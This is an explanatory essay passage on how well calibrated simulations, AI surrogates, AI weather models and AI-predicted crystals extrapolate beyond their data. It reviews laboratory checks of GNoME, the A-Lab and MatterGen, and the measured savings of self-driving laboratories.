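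Suppose an engineer measures the machine perfectly, with no noise, at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The usual way to calibrate is to choose the θ that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For this simulation, that means multiplying each effort by the measured work, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the squared efforts:

$$\theta = \frac{16.74}{30} \approx 0.558$$

| Effort | Real work | Simulated work | Error |
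|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.558 | −9.9% |
| 2 | 1.182 | 1.116 | −5.6% |
| 3 | 1.696 | 1.674 | −1.3% |
| 4 | 2.167 | 2.232 | +3.0% |
| 10 | 4.333 | 5.579 | +28.7% |

An engineer who needed errors below 10 per cent could fairly call this simulation validated for efforts from 1 to 4. But its prediction is 29 per cent too high at an effort of 10 and 72 per cent too high at 20.

Using the true θ would make the simulation less accurate. With θ at 0.65, the simulated work at an effort of 10 is 6.5, which is 50 per cent too high. The calibrated value does better because its error partly offsets the missing friction. Oreskes and colleagues warned about this kind of cancellation.

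Taking more measurements in the same range does not help either. The slides *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) give results for noisy measurements spread between efforts of 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements, the estimate of θ is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, it is 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value is three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second. Unlimited data would give an estimate of 0.565, which is still wrong, with no uncertainty.

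In one of his cases, the extra data made the estimate less accurate. The estimate happened to be almost exactly right, at 0.656, with 31 measurements between 0.1 and 2, but it fell to 0.611 with 91.

O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a warm medium and later cools as the medium cools. The simulated temperature curve has roughly the right shape, but the simulation uses the wrong formula for the cooling. When O'Hagan calibrates it on 91 measurements from the early part of the heating, it gives a peak temperature of 19.4, give or take 1.6. The real peak is 12.2, and the calculated peak comes more than twice as late. When the measurements run past the peak, the calculated peak temperature is within 3 per cent of the real one.

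An engineer could take it as a warning that the best θ for the machine changes with the range of efforts measured. It is 0.605 for efforts up to 2, 0.565 for efforts up to 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. If θ is a real property of the machine, it should not depend on that range. Weapons designers had a similar warning before 1992, because they needed different calibrations for tests of closely related designs.

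### What it takes to extrapolate

One remedy is to estimate the discrepancy along with θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent it with a *Gaussian process*, a flexible statistical curve about which little is assumed beyond its smoothness and typical size. Between efforts of 0 and 4 this works well, and the predictions improve as data accumulate. At an effort of 6 more data do not help, and further out the predictions get worse. There are no data at these efforts to shape the curve, so the prediction reverts to that of the simulation, which leaves out friction.

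Measurements determine only the sum of the simulation's output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 4, the engineer can explain the measured 2.167 with θ = 0.65 and a discrepancy of −0.433, or with θ = 0.5 and a discrepancy of +0.167. For any θ, some discrepancy fits the data perfectly. To predict the result at an effort of 10 using θ = 0.65, the engineer would have to know that the discrepancy there is −2.167, which the engineer cannot learn from measurements below 4.

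Suppose instead that the engineer suspects friction and tries a curved formula, ax − bx². Calibrated on the same four measurements, it fits them to within about 0.5 per cent, an error that ordinary measurement noise would hide. But it is 10 per cent too low at an effort of 10 and 56 per cent too low at 20. It also implies that beyond an effort of about 13, more effort gets less done.

An engineer who knew the correct form of the friction law would need only two exact measurements. Fitting the formula ax/(1 + bx) to the results at efforts of 1 and 2 gives a = 0.65 and b = 0.05, which predict the result at an effort of 10 exactly. In this case, no number of extra measurements would make up for using the wrong equation.

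Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true θ only when they add realistic information about the discrepancy. O'Hagan's slides give the example that friction loss is zero at zero effort and grows as effort increases. Even this partial knowledge improves the results. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), which reworks the same machine, says such conditions are not easy to obtain. To extrapolate, the engineer also needs to know how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has measured it, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

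Statisticians are still working on this problem. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) tested a new method on mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. The mirrors reflect less light after heating. They had 100 observations at temperatures between 250 and 500 degrees. They calibrated five methods on the observations up to 400 degrees and compared the methods' predictions with the rest.

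The paper's own method had the smallest errors. Its 90 per cent ranges contained every high-temperature measurement, which suggests they were a little too wide. An established method gave 90 per cent ranges that contained none of the measurements. All five methods used the same simulation and data, so the difference came from their assumptions about the discrepancy.

This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the company that supplied the data had them altered for confidentiality. The high-temperature results also existed before the comparison, so this was not a prediction in the sense that aviation regulators require. The method also assumes by default that the discrepancy averages zero over chosen regions of the data. That would be false for the machine, because friction only takes work away.

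So a statistical method can use knowledge about what a simulation leaves out, but that knowledge has to come from physics or experiments. The lack of a measure of how close a new warhead is to the tested ones is a version of the same problem. AI might well supply some of the knowledge. A system trained on the engineering literature would quickly flag friction as a likely omission, and could propose several friction laws and the measurement that would best distinguish them, but someone would still have to run the machine at a higher effort.

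### Surrogates and their speed

A surrogate trained on the machine's simulation would learn to return θx. Even if it copied the simulation perfectly, it would predict 5.58 at an effort of 10, where the real machine delivers 4.33. Any errors in copying the simulation would come on top of that. Testing the surrogate against new simulation runs measures only the copying errors, so it can score 99.9 per cent and still be 29 per cent wrong about the machine at that effort.

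Surrogates are attractive because they are fast. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes the simulation of particle detectors, where a single collision takes 1 to 10 seconds to calculate and a thorough analysis may need up to ten billion collisions. At 10 seconds each, that would occupy one processor for about 3,000 years. Surrogates can be 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, which at best would cut the time to less than two weeks.

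Grosso and colleagues warn that errors in the original simulation can spread through the whole analysis and lead to a false discovery. A surrogate can add a subtler error by getting the proportions of different kinds of collision wrong, even if each simulated collision looks realistic. Physicists use those proportions to discover particles.

Surrogates are also hard to check near failure, where engineers most need them. The National Academies wrote in 2023 that measuring the limits of surrogates was still an unsolved mathematical problem for complicated systems. They noted that a weapon system often behaves least regularly close to failure, and that data on failures are scarce. They expected AI to complement physics-based simulation in the weapons laboratories rather than replace it. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but failure data are still scarce.

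Some published speedups are also smaller than they look. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), the physicists Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluids and similar systems. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79 per cent) used a weak baseline. Either the standard method was not efficient for the problem, or the comparison did not hold accuracy or running time equal.

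The second fault can account for most of a speedup. Making the grid of a three-dimensional simulation four times coarser in each direction leaves 64 times fewer points and allows time steps four times longer, so the simulation takes 256 times less work. If a learned solver is 1,000 times faster than the fine simulation but only as accurate as the coarse one, it is only about four times faster than a conventional simulation of the same accuracy.

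Training a surrogate also takes computing time. Livermore's fusion forecasters ran about 30,000 simulations to train one, then used it about a million times in one step of the analysis. Counting that step alone, the surrogate could reduce computing time by at most about 33-fold, however fast it ran. That is still a large reduction, and it grows with each reuse.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers publish their successes and leave out their failures. Their review covers only one family of equations, and the papers in it are now at least two years old, so the proportion may have improved. In 16 of the 76 papers, the learned solver outperformed the baseline in a fair comparison, so the review doesn't show that learned solvers are useless. But a forecaster of AI progress who takes a thousandfold speedup from an abstract should first check which baseline the solver was compared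 with.

### Storms stronger than the training data

New weather models are judged against a strong baseline, the forecasts that governments already issue. Several AI models have beaten those forecasts on standard measures of accuracy. Most were trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes by combining observations with its own physics-based simulation.

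A good average score is weak evidence that an AI weather model can forecast the rarest storms. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records. The team trained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on the ERA5 record from 1979 to 2015 with the strongest storms removed.

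The researchers trained one version of the model on all the data and another with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the three highest classes of wind speed, removed. For a third version they removed such storms only from the North Atlantic, and for a fourth only from the western Pacific. They then used each version to forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All the versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather. The version trained without any strong storms underestimated the Category 5 storms, predicting cyclones of only about Category 2. The versions trained without strong storms in just one ocean did better, showing some skill at forecasting them in that ocean.

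A forecaster who compared only the global scores would have had no reason to prefer one version to another. The result for single oceans is more hopeful, because it suggests that the network can apply what it has learned about strong storms in one place to another, although it can't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

A later paper from the same group, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), adds support for this. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the heaviest rainfall in the training data for that region, and the AI model GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers attribute the success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, and found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker storms.

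Their 2025 experiment was a harsher test than real use, because working forecast systems keep strong storms in their training data. It also tested only one model design. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), the most direct reply so far, examines three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. These models give a range of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. The two versions adapted for everyday forecasting improved on the European Centre's physics-based forecasts, and by a larger proportion near cyclones than globally.

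The newer models' success answers the practical worry better than the scientific one, because their training data included strong cyclones. It doesn't show that they could forecast a storm stronger than any on record. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Centre's main simulation still did better than several leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than the physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

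The newer cyclone study also contains an example of an inherited error. ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve the core of an intense cyclone, so it understates the strongest winds. Developers gave the everyday versions extra training on more detailed data, but the forecast intensities stayed close to those in ERA5.

One possible remedy is to generate the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would make it hit the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered Fiona followed a path like Sandy's and had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, which generally means a more intense storm. They repeated this with four other hurricanes and suggested that such storms could serve as training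 data.

Simulated extreme storms would fill a gap in the record. But if the model that produced them gets the physics wrong, a network trained on them will learn the same mistake.

### Where exact laws extrapolate

Physicists can reasonably reply that a simulation built on an exact law, rather than just fitted to old data, should predict correctly even in conditions nobody has measured, if the law is right and the computer can solve it. For example, air speeds up in proportion to the force on it in a Category 5 storm just as in a breeze, which is probably why physics-based forecasts handle record-breaking weather better than forecasts fitted to past data.

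Physicists first calculated the merger of two black holes from Einstein's equations in 2005, before anyone had observed one. In September 2015, detectors in the United States picked up gravitational waves from such a merger, and the signal matched the calculated pattern. Grosso and colleagues note that a single event was enough for a discovery. Physicists now routinely use calculated patterns to search for further signals.

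Black holes are unusually favourable cases for simulation because a few numbers for mass and spin describe each one almost completely. A groundwater model starts from a well-tested law, but it also needs the properties of every block of rock. Newton's laws were never in doubt for the Millennium Bridge, but engineers can't derive from them how hard a walker pushes.

The law itself may also fail outside the range where people have tested it. Astronomers had known for decades that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's law predicted. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and observers found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain a small, similar-looking discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist. Newton's law is slightly wrong so close to the Sun, and Einstein later corrected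 it.

Scientists often know the right physical laws but can't calculate exactly what they predict. Weather models can't follow every droplet in a cloud, so they use approximate rules with adjustable inputs, and these rules may not hold in a record storm. In chemistry, quantum mechanics describes ordinary molecules extremely well, but an exact solution has to keep track of all the electrons together. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates, so even a crude grid of ten points per coordinate would require storing 10³⁰ numbers, far more than any computer could hold.

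Better methods exist for small molecules, and AI or other research may bring further improvements. But for most solid materials, chemists still use approximations that they have checked against substances already measured. A calculation for a new material is therefore most reliable when the material resembles one of those substances.

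## Materials predicted by AI and what laboratories found

For solids, chemists most often use an approximation called *density functional theory* (DFT). It works with the density of electrons at each point in space rather than following every electron, which reduces a water molecule's thirty coordinates to three. In principle the density determines the energy exactly, but nobody knows the exact formula, so chemists use approximate formulas called functionals.

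Since 2023, AI companies and universities have used DFT and neural networks to predict hundreds of thousands of new crystals, and laboratories have tried to make a few of them. These predictions are much easier to check than predictions about a warhead or a fusion capsule, because a chemist can often try to make a crystal within days.

### From a calculated energy to a useful material

A crystal with a low energy can still be unstable, because its atoms might reach an even lower energy by separating into other compounds. Suppose two elements, A and B, form a known compound AB, whose energy is 100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the pure elements. The four atoms in a proposed compound, AB₃, could instead form AB and two atoms of pure B, with an average energy of −50 meV per atom. If DFT gives AB₃ an energy of −60 meV per atom, it is stable by 10 meV per atom. If DFT gives −40,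 AB₃ would tend to break up. Chemists call the boundary formed by the lowest-energy combinations the *convex hull*. A compound on the hull is stable against all the competitors whose energies have been calculated, but an uncalculated one could still have a lower energy.

A chemist then has to find a way to make the compound, confirm what the synthesis produced, and measure the product's properties. If the compound is useful, a manufacturer has to make it cheaply in large quantities.

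DFT usually predicts the distances between atoms to within a per cent or two, but the energy differences that decide whether a compound is on the hull are often small enough for DFT's energy errors to matter. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) checked 31 proposed compounds in more than one public database of DFT results and found that 14 were stable in one database and unstable in another. DFT can also underestimate the stability of real crystals. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Materials Project database lists 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull, and that cristobalite, a common natural form, is not among them.

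Most of these calculations also assume a temperature of absolute zero, with each element in its own set of positions. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and heat favours this disorder. If two elements share a set of positions equally, disorder lowers the free energy, which decides what is stable at a given temperature, by

$$kT \ln 2$$

for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. That comes to 18 meV at room temperature and 76 meV at 1,000 °C, an ordinary furnace temperature. If keeping the elements apart saves less energy than this, the furnace will tend to mix them. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that about half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) contain some disorder. The ICSD is the main catalogue of crystals that people have actually made, and *Substitution-Based Analysis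 of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) puts its size at 245,944 entries.

Neural networks trained on DFT results can estimate energies far faster than DFT. They inherit its errors, but their speed lets researchers screen lists of candidate materials that would be much too long to check with DFT alone.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Google DeepMind produced one of the longest lists of predicted materials with a system called GNoME. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals. A neural network picked those likely to be stable, DFT calculated their energies, and the team added the results to the network's training data. Over six rounds, the share of the network's choices that DFT confirmed rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. The team calls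 this share the hit rate, but it is based only on calculations, not laboratory tests.

The search found 2.2 million structures more stable than their known competitors. Many also competed with one another, which left 381,000 new crystals on the updated hull, about eight times the 48,000 known before. When the team recalculated the two- and three-element crystals with a more accurate functional, 84 per cent stayed stable, so the choice of functional changed the result for about one in six.

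Experimenters working independently had already made 736 of the predicted crystals. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can find real compounds. They make up only 0.2 per cent of the list, but this share does not measure GNoME's success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined parts of the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. By their counts, about 11 per cent of the entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Actinium appears in some 6,750 entries, although a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Another entry, TbSmF₃₀, has so much fluorine that some of it forms separate fluorine molecules inside the crystal, which no known fluoride contains.

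Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known crystal with a matching structure for every one. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74 per cent of the entries had such a match, all ten would match less than one time in twenty. A prediction with a match can still be useful, since putting different elements into a known structure can give a new and useful compound. But most of the ten differed from the known crystal partly because the calculation had assigned similar elements to separate positions.

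*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) tests this weakness directly by swapping similar elements between positions in 23 GNoME crystals and recalculating the energies. Scrambling the order typically raised the energy by 0.1 meV per atom, compared with 36 meV for ten crystals known from experiments. Heat would easily overcome a difference of 0.1 meV. The 23 crystals had already failed a plausibility test, so the result doesn't show what share of the whole list would come out disordered.

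*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how many GNoME crystals chemists could make. Its model, trained to recognise such compounds, classified 92,310 of 554,054 (17 per cent) as synthesisable. The model cannot handle disorder, so some of these may not form as predicted either. Still, Cheetham and Seshadri observe that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring compounds that were already known. Even a mostly wrong list could be valuable if chemists had an easy way to find the right entries.

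### The A-Lab and how to read an X-ray pattern

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its collaborators reported using robots to make predicted compounds. Their paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), describes a system called the A-Lab. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from X-ray measurements. The team originally reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent.

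The dispute that followed was largely about the X-ray measurements. X-rays scatter from the regular layers of atoms in a powder and produce a pattern of peaks. To identify the powder, a researcher proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it would give and adjusts the details until that pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This is a kind of calibration, with the usual weakness that more than one structure may fit.

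Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes and found errors in the analysis of 35. The fit was too poor to be meaningful in 18 cases. In 24, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the measurements gave no evidence of order. Three compounds were correctly identified but already known. They concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

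One of the targets was Mg₃NiO₄. In the structure predicted by DFT, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacks that peak and fits a random blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years.

In other cases the X-ray measurement could not show whether the atoms were ordered. X-rays scatter from electrons. A tin atom has 50 and an antimony atom has 51, so an ordered arrangement of the two elements looks almost the same as a random one. Five of the A-Lab's compounds belong to the same family as the pigment Naples yellow. Leeman and colleagues think that all five are disordered compounds that chemists had already described in the 1980s.

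Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data and reanalysed the other 40 claimed successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding the other four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent, counting partly disordered versions as successes.

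In the correction, the A-Lab team concedes much of the argument about novelty, but the two sides still disagree about what some of the powders contained. A basic novelty check would have taken very little computing. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* reports that an automatic search of the ICSD took seconds to find close matches for all 43 compounds the A-Lab had claimed, including partial successes.

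The A-Lab never obtained 17 of its targets. Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of these failures to slow reactions, and two of those 11 targets formed when people reground the powders and heated them further. In three cases they suspect that the calculations were wrong. All attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, gave LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that lies 120 meV above the hull in DFT calculations. Only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes produced their targets, and success had no clear connection with the target's calculated stability.

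### MatterGen and a measured property

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals that should have a desired property. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, tested it on bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression from all sides. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values, filtered them down to 75 and tried to make four. They succeeded with one, TaCr₂O₆, which came out disordered.

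The team had asked MatterGen for a crystal with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa), and DFT predicted 222 GPa for the one it proposed. Four measurements averaged 158 GPa, and the highest was 169. The team uses the highest as its best estimate because pores in the sample would make it seem softer, and reports that the result is within 20 per cent of the target. Two errors partly cancel in that comparison, because the crystal's calculated value was above the target and DFT overestimated the measured value. The DFT prediction was 31 per cent above the highest measurement and 41 per cent above the average.

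Even the measured value depends on a calculation. The instrument pressed a tip into the sample to find Young's modulus E, which describes stretching and compression in one direction. The team converted it to a bulk modulus K with the formula

$$K = \frac{E}{3(1 - 2\nu)}$$

where ν, Poisson's ratio, is how much a material narrows when stretched. DFT gave ν as 0.30. The highest measurement therefore corresponds to a Young's modulus of about 203 GPa. With the same stiffness, a ν of 0.25 would give a bulk modulus of 135 GPa, and 0.35 would give 225, slightly more than the prediction. An independent measurement of ν would have made this a much better test of DFT.

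TaCr₂O₆ was not new either. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had made the disordered form in 1971. MatterGen's team had screened its candidates against 117,652 disordered crystals as well as ordered ones, which shows how hard it is to establish novelty from databases. According to *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026), about two thirds of MatterGen's crystals share a chemical composition with at least one of the 14.6 million structures in the paper's database, though many of those structures are only predictions.

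A rediscovery has some value as evidence, because a model that proposes a compound missing from its training data has made a correct prediction even if a chemist found it first. Zeni and colleagues count more than 2,000 such matches with the ICSD. MatterGen also requires fewer calculations than screening. With 180 DFT calculations of bulk modulus, it found 106 crystals predicted to exceed 400 GPa, while screening an existing list found 40.

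### How often predicted compounds form

Prein and colleagues, who include researchers at the French company Altrove, trained a model to distinguish compounds that chemists had made from those that existed only as calculations. They used it, along with other filters, a language model's web search and an expert's judgement, to cut 4.4 million predicted structures to 80. They tried to make 24 of these in experiments that took three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be measured. Seven of the other 16 matched their targets, though one target made up only 3.3 per cent of its sample, and most of the seven turned out to be known already. In an earlier attempt, with a model that considered only the chemical formula, the team had made none of its nine targets.

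Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 three-element compounds from public databases by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Eight formed an ordered compound of the right composition, though two of these had a slightly different structure from the one with the lowest calculated energy. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and most of the rest separated into other compounds. The group later did a more thorough search and found that three of the eight were already in the scientific literature.

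In two earlier tests of predicted compounds, Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16, while Narayan and colleagues made none of 15.

| Test | Attempted | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| MatterGen | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
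| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The counts of compounds formed are only roughly comparable, because the A-Lab and MatterGen teams accepted disordered versions and Di Gianluca's group did not. But 15 of the 19 new compounds come from a single test, by Gautier's group, which worked within one well-understood chemical family and did its own calculations for the competing compounds. Its six purest products were stable by at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the typical margin among the eight compounds that formed for Di Gianluca's group. Narayan's group made similar calculations for sulfides and selenides but made no new compounds, so careful calculation of the competitors was not enough, and the choice of family probably mattered a great deal.

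A failed synthesis is also weaker evidence than a successful one. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) argues that chemists can be confident that a compound cannot be made only after they have tried all the possible conditions, sometimes with several methods. Some of the compounds that did not form in the arc furnace might form at a lower temperature.

Di Gianluca's group found a simple filter for identifying the targets likely to form. Eleven of the 34 targets met its three criteria: a low predicted risk of disorder, an energy below the hull in one particular database, and a structure that a learned model predicted would not collapse under its own vibrations. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The filter needs no new DFT calculations.

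If the filter works as well on new targets, it would cut the number of experiments by two thirds without losing any compounds. But it was derived from existing results and may not carry over to other chemistry. Five of the 15 compounds that Gautier's group made had a predicted risk of disorder above the filter's limit, so the filter would have rejected a third of that group's successes. The review *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) says that existing methods for predicting whether chemists can make a compound are unreliable.

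Better functionals should help with errors like the one for LaMnO₃. *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025) cites functionals that researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft developed with neural networks, and includes a chapter on making such functionals reliable for systems unlike their training data. A perfect functional would remove the error in the energy at absolute zero, but researchers would still have to account for heat and disorder, compare each material with the right competing phases, and find a way to synthesize it.

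### Which steps have become shorter

AI has greatly shortened two of the five steps from calculation to manufacture: calculating a crystal's energy and comparing it with the energies of competing materials. GNoME screened a billion candidates, which no laboratory could have done.

Computation has shortened the third step, synthesis, mainly by reducing the number of compounds and recipes worth trying. Each attempt still takes about as long as before. The A-Lab heated its powders for four hours at a time, which was often too short, and Di Gianluca's group kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. At the A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, working through GNoME's 381,000 crystals would take about 310 years. A hundred such laboratories could do it in just over three years, so money and floor space, as well as time, limit the work.

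Synthesis also includes identifying the product, and computers now do more of that work. In 2026, Di Gianluca's group had Anthropic's Claude models fit the X-ray patterns and search the literature. The researchers checked the output and made all the final decisions about what the samples contained.

The fourth step, measuring properties, still requires a sample. Calculated properties help chemists decide what to make, but MatterGen's single test suggests errors of perhaps a third, and a useful material needs several properties at once. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent magnet, for example, needs a suitable magnetic order and must keep that order at its operating temperature, neither of which they calculated. None of these projects reached the fifth step, manufacture, where a compound also has to be cheap, pure and durable.

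## Automated laboratories and better-chosen experiments

Even when researchers can't skip an experiment, they may be able to learn more from it or finish it sooner. *Self-driving laboratories*, such as the A-Lab, are meant to do both. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to help choose the next one.

The idea is older than today's AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to two robots from King's own research. Adam, described in 2009, tested hypotheses about yeast genes. Eve, described in 2015, looked for drugs. Later laboratories copied Eve's cycle of predicting, choosing, testing and learning.

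### How the software chooses

Suppose a laboratory wants to make the strongest possible ceramic and can vary the furnace temperature, the heating time and the amount of an additive. After testing a dozen samples, it fits a statistical model to the results. The model is often a Gaussian process, the flexible curve that Kennedy and O'Hagan used for model discrepancy. For each untried recipe, it gives a predicted strength and an uncertainty, which is small near the recipes already tried and large elsewhere.

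A laboratory that always made the recipe with the highest prediction would keep changing its best sample slightly and might miss something much better. If it always made the most uncertain one, it would learn a great deal about ceramics, most of them bad. *Bayesian optimisation* is a family of rules for balancing the two aims. One common rule, called expected improvement, scores a recipe by how far it would beat the best sample so far, averaged over all the strengths it might turn out to have. Anything short of the record counts as zero:

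$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \max(0,\; y - y_{\text{best}})$$

Here y is the strength of the new sample and y_best is the record, say 104. Recipe A is a small change to the record holder, with a predicted strength of 105 and a standard deviation of 2. Recipe B is unlike anything the laboratory has made, with a predicted strength of 95 and a standard deviation of 15. If the errors follow a bell curve, A has a 69 per cent chance of beating the record, but probably by a small margin, so it scores 1.4. B has only a 27 per cent chance of beating the record but could exceed it by a wide margin, so it scores 2.5 and the robot makes B.

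If B has a measured strength of 88, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and reduces their uncertainty. A may then have the highest score. The cycle continues until the scores are too small to justify another sample or the money runs out.

This kind of model can start with no physics because new measurements keep correcting it. But the measurements have to be right. The A-Lab's software misread some of its X-ray patterns, and a laboratory that used such readings to choose its next experiments would choose badly.

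### Measured savings and their baselines

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects published measurements of how many experiments an optimiser saves. It uses an *acceleration factor*, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the optimiser needs. The 33 factors it lists range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

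As with learned solvers for fluid equations, much depends on the baseline. Grouping the 33 factors by reference method gives a less uniform picture:

| Reference method | Benchmarks | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 2–100 | 5 |
| Settings spread evenly over the range | 6 | 2.5–61 | 35 |
| Another algorithm, or another version of the same one | 6 | 1.4–20 | 6.5 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

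Random choice is a convenient baseline because its progress is predictable. A laboratory that picks recipes at random needs 69 tries for an even chance of hitting one of the best 1 per cent. But few chemists work that way, so a factor of 5 over random choice is weak evidence of how many tries a method would save compared with a good chemist.

The two comparisons with people are weak evidence. In one, human experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis and the optimiser took ten. That problem had only one setting to adjust, and people handle such problems well. The other compares people with random search instead of an optimiser, and lists random search as 1.3 times as fast at finding a conductive electrolyte. An optimiser in the same study was six times as fast as random search, so it may have been about eight times as fast as the people, if both comparisons used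 the same target.

A better contest pitted an optimiser against 50 expert chemists, using laboratory results for a reaction with ten variables. After five experiments the chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher than the optimiser's. By the fifteenth the optimiser had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists presumably led at first because of their knowledge of chemistry. A language model could supply the optimiser with similar knowledge, which might remove this early disadvantage.

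Most of the 33 benchmarks replayed old data. Only seven used new physical experiments for both the optimiser and the method it was compared with, and the factor of 100 came from a campaign simulated with a model fitted to earlier measurements. Adesiji and colleagues also found that only 40 per cent of 111 papers on self-driving laboratories had measured performance directly. Laboratories that gained little from the optimiser have less reason to publish the result, so the true median may well be lower than 6.

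Even one set of experiments can give very different factors for how much an optimiser reduces testing. Researchers looking for a tough crossed-barrel structure tested a grid of 600 designs, three times each. An optimiser found better designs with 18 times fewer experiments, or 56 times fewer under a different definition of success. If the factor of 18 counts all 1,800 grid tests, the optimiser ran about 100, and testing each grid design only once would have reduced the factor to six.

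An optimiser can also find a better result than random search in the same number of experiments. This gain, measured by the *enhancement factor*, ranged from 10 per cent for crossed barrels to 23-fold for a catalyst search. It depends heavily on how much better the best option is than a typical one. The advantage usually peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting and then shrinks as random search catches up. For ten settings, that means 100 to 200 experiments. A chemist with a robot can run that many, but the National Ignition Facility would need about ten to twenty years to make as many full attempts.

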